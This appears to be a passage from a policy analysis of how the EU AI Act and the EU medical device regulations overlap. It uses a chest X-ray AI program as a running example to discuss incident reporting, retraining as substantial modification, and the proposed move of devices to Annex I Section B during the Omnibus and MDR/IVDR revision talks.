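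One fault can still lead to two reports. If the company found that the program missed far more tumours in one ethnic group, it would report the injuries under the MDR and might have to report unlawful discrimination under the AI Act, possibly to another authority. It would first have to decide whether the difference broke the law, which is harder than judging whether a patient came to harm. The Commission consulted on draft guidance from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the draft requires only an indirect link between the system and the harm, and gives an incorrect medical analysis as an example. A device injury would itself go into the MDR report, but the same approach to causation could require a report under the AI Act when a doctor relied on the program and treated some patients worse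 than others.

### Retraining the chest X-ray program

Merging is hardest when the manufacturer changes the software. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. The text published by Osborne Clarke defines this as a change after sale that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The MDR has no general definition of a "significant change", and MedTech Europe points out that the accepted test comes from MDCG guidance. For a Class III device, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use, and it can often do so with a supplement to the existing certificate.

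Suppose the X-ray company retrains its program on 100,000 new images, many of them from women and younger patients. The program's purpose stays the same, and tests show that the new version finds more tumours. Under the MDR, the company would ask its notified body to approve the change, because the program's performance has changed. If the body was satisfied with the tests, it could issue a supplement.

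Under the AI Act, whether retraining requires a new assessment depends on whether the company planned it and, if it didn't, on what "affects" means in the definition of substantial modification. New images change the data that Article 10 regulates, even if they improve it. The definition can be read to cover any effect on compliance, including an improvement, or only a deterioration. On the first reading, every unplanned retraining needs a new assessment, while on the second, the company could avoid one by showing that the new images represent patients better. Practice under the MDR does not resolve the ambiguity, because the MDCG treats substantial modification as an "autonomous concept" of the AI Act.

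MedTech Europe has asked since 2024 for the two tests to match. In 2025 it warned that notified bodies might otherwise reach different conclusions and repeat whole assessments for routine updates. Its criticism of the Act is well founded on this point. The 2026 amendment did not change the definition of substantial modification. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on the term, and someone will then have to work out how they apply to devices.

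A manufacturer can avoid much of the difficulty by planning changes in advance. The X-ray company could state in its original file that it will retrain the program twice a year, where the images will come from, and what share of tumours each new version must find in men and in women. Once the notified body has assessed this plan, changes within it are not substantial modifications under the Act. The MDCG adds that they do not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. Its answer concerns systems that continue to learn after sale, which does not quite describe a program that the company retrains itself. The Act's definition exempts planned changes to any system, but the exemption under the MDR is less secure because it rests on non-binding guidance.

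A plan written years earlier might also not cover the retraining a program needs if it performs badly on images from a new type of scanner. Changes to models from outside suppliers are even harder to plan for. In *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates Key implications for MedTech* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper asked how manufacturers should validate a device when another company hosts its core AI components, and how they should deal with updates to a model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training. The amended Article 25 requires the manufacturer and its supplier to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. This will help if the agreement obliges the supplier to announce updates in advance.

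The exemption for devices already on the market in August 2028 uses yet another term, "significant changes" in design. The MDCG had understood the exemption to cover only individual units sold before the deadline. According to a recital of the 2026 amendment, however, a manufacturer that has sold one unit by then may keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays unchanged. If the X-ray company sold its program to a single hospital in July 2028, it could keep supplying that version to others for years. Retraining the program in 2029 might bring it under the whole of the AI Act, so the company would have a reason to delay an update that finds more tumours.

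The cost of the overlap is unclear. MedTech Europe gave no figure in its March 2024 paper, and in its 2025 paper it warned that repeated assessments would raise manufacturers' costs but did not estimate by how much. A useful estimate would have to separate duplicated work from new duties such as logging, because aligning the two laws would save only the cost of the duplication.

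## The attempt to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I

Most overlaps between the AI Act and device law exist because the Act lists the MDR and IVDR in Section A of Annex I. If legislators moved the two regulations to Section B, an AI device could still be high-risk, but hardly any of the Act would apply to it directly. The European Commission proposed the move in December 2025. Parliament voted for it in March 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus, but the Council, which represents the member states, blocked it in May. The proposal is now before both institutions again as part of the revision of the MDR and IVDR.

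### How Section B works

Article 2(2) of the 2024 Act lists the few provisions that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products: Article 6(1), which makes the system high-risk; Articles 102 to 109, which amend the product laws; and Article 112, under which the Commission reviews the Act. Article 57, on supervised test programmes known as regulatory sandboxes, applies only once the product law has incorporated the AI requirements. The list omits Articles 8 to 15 and, read literally, also the bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50.

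Section B covers vehicles, aircraft, ships' equipment and railways, among other things. Articles 102 to 109 insert a similar sentence into eight laws on these products, requiring the Commission to take the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 into account when it adopts certain further acts on AI safety components. A carmaker therefore has no duty under the AI Act itself to make its driving software keep logs, and would have one only if the Commission added it to the rules on vehicles. The phrase "take into account" also leaves the Commission some freedom to adapt a requirement to the product.

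The 2024 Act contains no such article for medical devices, so moving the MDR and IVDR from one list to the other would not by itself bring any AI requirements into device law. The Commission's draft revision therefore includes powers to lay them down through delegated and implementing acts. The Commission adopts a delegated act on authority that Parliament and Council have given it, and either of them can block the result. The obvious place for the new requirements is the list of general safety and performance requirements that every device must meet. (Confusingly, this list is Annex I of the MDR and of the IVDR.)

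For the company that makes the chest X-ray program, the two sections compare as follows.

| Matter | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15 | Apply directly from August 2028 | Apply only in the form the Commission writes into device law |
| Designation of the notified body | Device law and AI Act | Device law only |
| The notified body's express right to see training data | Yes, under Annex VII | Only if device law adds it |
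| Unplanned retraining | Company must apply the tests of both laws | Company applies the MDR test only |
| Duties of the hospital | Trained staff must oversee the program, and the hospital must keep its logs | None from the AI Act |

Moving medical devices to Section B would settle the disputes over retraining and double designation, which the 2026 amendment left open. The hospital's duties would be the hardest part of the AI Act to replace, because the general safety and performance requirements describe what a device must be like, and a rule that a hospital must assign trained people to oversee it does not fit easily among them.

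### How the demand developed

MedTech Europe did not propose moving medical devices to Section B in its 2025 papers. In August 2025, it made six requests about the AI Act, all of which would have adjusted the Act or its timetable and left devices in Section A. The most ambitious was to postpone the Act's application to devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2029.

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November. It kept devices in Section A, and the high-risk duties for them would apply after a decision that standards and guidance were ready, or by 2 August 2028 at the latest. MedTech Europe's *Europe’s health innovation needs true digital simplification* (2025), published the next day, welcomed several of the changes and repeated the request for August 2029. It asked for "coherence" with the MDR and IVDR, again without proposing to move them to Section B.

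On 16 December, less than a month after the Omnibus, the European Commission proposed the move in a separate draft law, the revision of the MDR and IVDR. The draft's full title refers to a change to the list in Annex I of the AI Act. In *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, the law firm Hogan Lovells called the move a "disruptive shift".

By 13 March 2026, MedTech Europe was asking for the move outright, writing in its response to the Omnibus consultation that policymakers "should move medical technologies from Annex I Section A to Section B". It had also dropped the fixed date of 2029 and instead wanted the duties to begin two years after a formal finding that standards, guidance and notified bodies were ready, which could have meant a much longer wait.

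In June 2026, MedTech Europe (2026) wrote that it had advocated a sectoral approach "from the very beginning", with the AI requirements reflected in the MDR and IVDR. That is true only in a loose sense. The association had wanted assessment under device procedures for years, and in 2023 it preferred a version of the Act that treated AI duties as fulfilled where device law already addressed them. But in its statement a day after the Commission published the Omnibus, it did not ask for the AI requirements to be written into device law. It took up that solution after the Commission had proposed it. This does not make the solution a bad one, but it suggests that the association had until then thought the Act workable with adjustments.

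### The Omnibus negotiations

The association got what it wanted on 26 March 2026, when Parliament agreed by a large majority to move both regulations to Section B, according to the trade publication Medical Device Network. In April, Olbrechts defended the vote, saying it changed how the AI requirements would reach devices but not their substance. He had worried that the Omnibus might remove AI-specific duties altogether "under the banner of simplification". He said AI devices would remain "fully subject to the relevant requirements" of the AI Act after the move. Under Article 2(2), that would be true only once those requirements had been written into device law.

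The Council wanted the AI Act and device law to keep applying in parallel. Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission met on 28 April but failed to agree. The relationship between the AI Act and product law was among the central issues. Meanwhile, MedTech Europe lobbied the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the member states' ambassadors in Brussels. It did so alongside COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging and health IT, and DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the technology industry.

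In the early hours of 7 May, negotiators reached a deal that kept medical devices in Section A but exempted machinery. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to "sustained pressure from Germany" and the result for devices to the Council. This is the losing side's account, but the association has reason to feel unequally treated. If the Act has to apply directly to a program that reads X-rays, it is not obvious why an industrial robot that could crush someone's hand should be exempt. The inconsistency doesn't show whether legislators should have exempted both products or neither.

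The deal also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in products by one year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Hogan Lovells and MedTech Europe's own paper of August 2025 both give the 2027 date. The association's June post instead gives the original date as 2 August 2026, which was the date for the sensitive uses in Annex III. Olbrechts likewise warned in April that the original duties would apply unless legislators adopted the Omnibus before August 2026, but devices covered only by Article 6(1) had another year. Legislators could therefore leave the question of Section B to the revision of device law without any of the disputed duties taking effect that summer.

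### The power to limit overlapping requirements

The Omnibus, in force since July 2026, included a smaller concession. MedTech Europe describes a "potential mechanism" for limiting certain AI Act requirements where sectoral law provides equivalent safeguards. Taylor Wessing (2026) likewise refers to a power to limit duplicate requirements.

A move to Section B would first exempt devices from almost the whole Act and then recreate the requirements in device law. Under the new power, every requirement instead continues to apply until device law is found to provide the same protection already, so those who say that the two laws overlap have to show it.

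For the chest X-ray program, the duty to control risks to patients' health would be a good candidate for removal, and the duties on logs and training data would be poor ones. The power could meet much of MedTech Europe's complaint if the AI Act mostly repeats device law, as MedTech Europe claims, but it would remove little if the Act adds as much as the MDCG believes.

For now, the power to limit the AI Act's requirements makes no practical difference to medical devices, because those requirements do not apply to them yet. It could become more useful if the Commission wrote rules on logs and training data into device law. The case for treating the two laws' requirements as equivalent would then be much stronger, and the corresponding parts of the AI Act could stop applying to devices one at a time. The result would be close to the single framework MedTech Europe wants, and at least one of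 the two laws would protect patients throughout the change.

### The same proposal in the revision of device law

On the day of the deal, MedTech Europe called the revision of the MDR and IVDR "the critical vehicle" for what the Omnibus had not resolved. The member states had been examining the draft article by article since 23 March. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report of 5 June, records that several delegations support "one regulatory framework" for AI devices, with a limited role for the AI Act.

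"Several" need not mean a majority, so the apparent reversal within a month may not be a real one. The report describes discussions in the Council's working party on medicines and devices, and the Council had not yet settled its position. Some delegations also wanted to add to the proposed powers on AI requirements, which suggests they thought the draft was incomplete.

Those powers also face a legal difficulty. Delegations questioned several provisions that would let the Commission change definitions, tasks and annexes by delegated act, which are, according to the report, "subject to legal scrutiny". Under the EU treaties, delegated acts can amend only the non-essential elements of a law. The report does not single out the AI powers, but a rule on how to choose training images for cancer software could easily be considered essential. If so, Parliament and Council would have to write it into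 the regulation themselves.

The Commission prepared no impact assessment for the revision. According to the progress report, the Commission considered one unnecessary because the key features of existing law would remain unchanged. This fairly describes much of the draft, which keeps notified bodies and national supervision. It is less convincing for the change to the AI Act, which would replace a set of binding requirements with a power to make new ones.

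### MedTech Europe's amendment

The association recognises that the draft leaves too much open. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026), dated two days before the Omnibus deal, proposes a new Article 5(8a) for both regulations. It would require the Commission to adopt a delegated act within 12 months of the revision's entry into force, amending the general safety and performance requirements to reflect the "relevant requirements" in Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) of the AI Act.

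This is a serious answer to the complaint that everything would depend on the Commission, because the Commission would have a deadline and a text to work from. It would still decide which requirements are relevant and how to make them consistent with device law, and it could miss the deadline. The AI Act required guidelines on high-risk classification by February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft that May.

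The amendment is also narrower than the position the association had stated a month earlier. Olbrechts wanted device law to reflect Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. The amendment does not mention Section 3, which contains the duties of companies and hospitals, including the quality management system and the hospital's oversight of the program. It also does not carry over the notified body's powers over training data in Annex VII, for which the MDR has no express equivalent. Those powers may be more useful than another general requirement when software has been trained on the wrong images.

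MedTech Europe argues for the move by comparing medical devices to aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) builds AI requirements into its existing safety rules. The association says this approach has "already proven successful", but its paper gives no results to support the claim. The comparison also leaves out that EASA is a single public agency that certifies aircraft designs for the whole Union, whereas device makers choose among dozens of notified bodies, many of them commercial companies. Vague requirements are more dangerous for devices because different notified bodies can interpret them differently.

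Its second argument is that one set of authorities should handle incidents with AI devices, because these often work together with other devices. This is reasonable, since if a glucose monitor and an insulin pump cause harm together, the investigating authority needs to see reports on both. But Section A does not normally split this work. Under Article 74(3) of the AI Act, the authority that supervises a product under its own law also supervises the AI in it, unless a member state arranges otherwise. The argument has some force for reports of fundamental rights breaches, which can still go to a different authority.

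The association's case also contains a tension. In May it argued that adding the AI Act to device law "does not raise the bar". Yet in its amendment it asks the Commission to copy the Act's requirements into device law, and in its paper it describes them as safeguards worth maintaining. If the requirements added nothing, there would be no reason to copy them. A better argument, which Olbrechts comes close to making, is that the requirements are useful and belong in device law, where assessors understand the clinical setting.

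### The critics and the risk of a gap

The most important objection concerns the time between leaving one regime and entering the other. As Olbrechts fairly described it, if future delegated acts and standards are to contain the AI safeguards, it may be unclear for a time whether either regime applies. He wrote that the association shared this concern, and he wanted specific requirements with clear application dates.

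A commentator, Gilbert, told Medical Device Network that bringing the AI requirements into the MDR was welcome, but with a "major caveat" about when and whether it would happen, and predicted a "disorderly transition". Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* that experts at a Brussels conference in February 2026 also thought the revision could delay the AI Act's application to devices.

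The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, opposes the move. Its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), issued in September as the EU's health ministers met, warned of a "sector exit" in which devices would leave the AI Act alongside the device reform. In December the association added that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

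Its members sell assessments, so they lose work when the law requires fewer of them. That interest is more relevant to the complaint about independent checks than to the one about Section B, because notified bodies would still assess the same devices after a move to Section B, with one designation instead of two. But inspection companies that have spent money preparing for the AI Act would have reason to regret that it no longer applied to their device work. Whether patients would be worse off depends on what replaces the Act for devices, and when.

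### The committee vote and the calendar

Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. Oliver Schenk, a German member of the centre-right EPP group, is in charge of the draft there. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely retained the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The TÜV-Verband still warned about exemptions from the AI Act the same day. Together, these suggest that the committee left the move to Section B broadly intact, which would be in line with Parliament's vote in March.

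The full Parliament has not yet voted. In June the Council expected the vote in early 2027. The two institutions must then agree on a common text. The Council resisted the same idea in May 2026, so there is little reason to expect a quick agreement on this part.

Even the association's own timetable is tight. The revision would have to enter into force by 2 August 2027, only months after Parliament's planned vote, for the 12 months in the proposed Article 5(8a) to end before the high-risk duties apply to devices. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, with negotiators working against a deadline. The revision is a much longer text, and after almost a year Parliament has not adopted its position.

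If the revision entered into force in March 2028 and moved devices to Section B at once, the company that makes the chest X-ray program would be exempt from the AI Act's requirements before they applied. The Commission would have until March 2029 to write new ones, so patients would go without the new safeguards for longer. If the revision came in early 2029, the company would first have to comply with the AI Act. Those requirements would then lapse, and the company would later have to meet a second version of them under the MDR, so it would pay to adapt twice.

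Legislators could prevent both by delaying the move until the new device requirements apply. MedTech Europe's amendment sets a deadline for the Commission but does not make the move conditional on the result. Meanwhile, a company planning to launch an AI device in late 2028 has to prepare for the AI Act as it stands, because it cannot know whether the revision will arrive in time.
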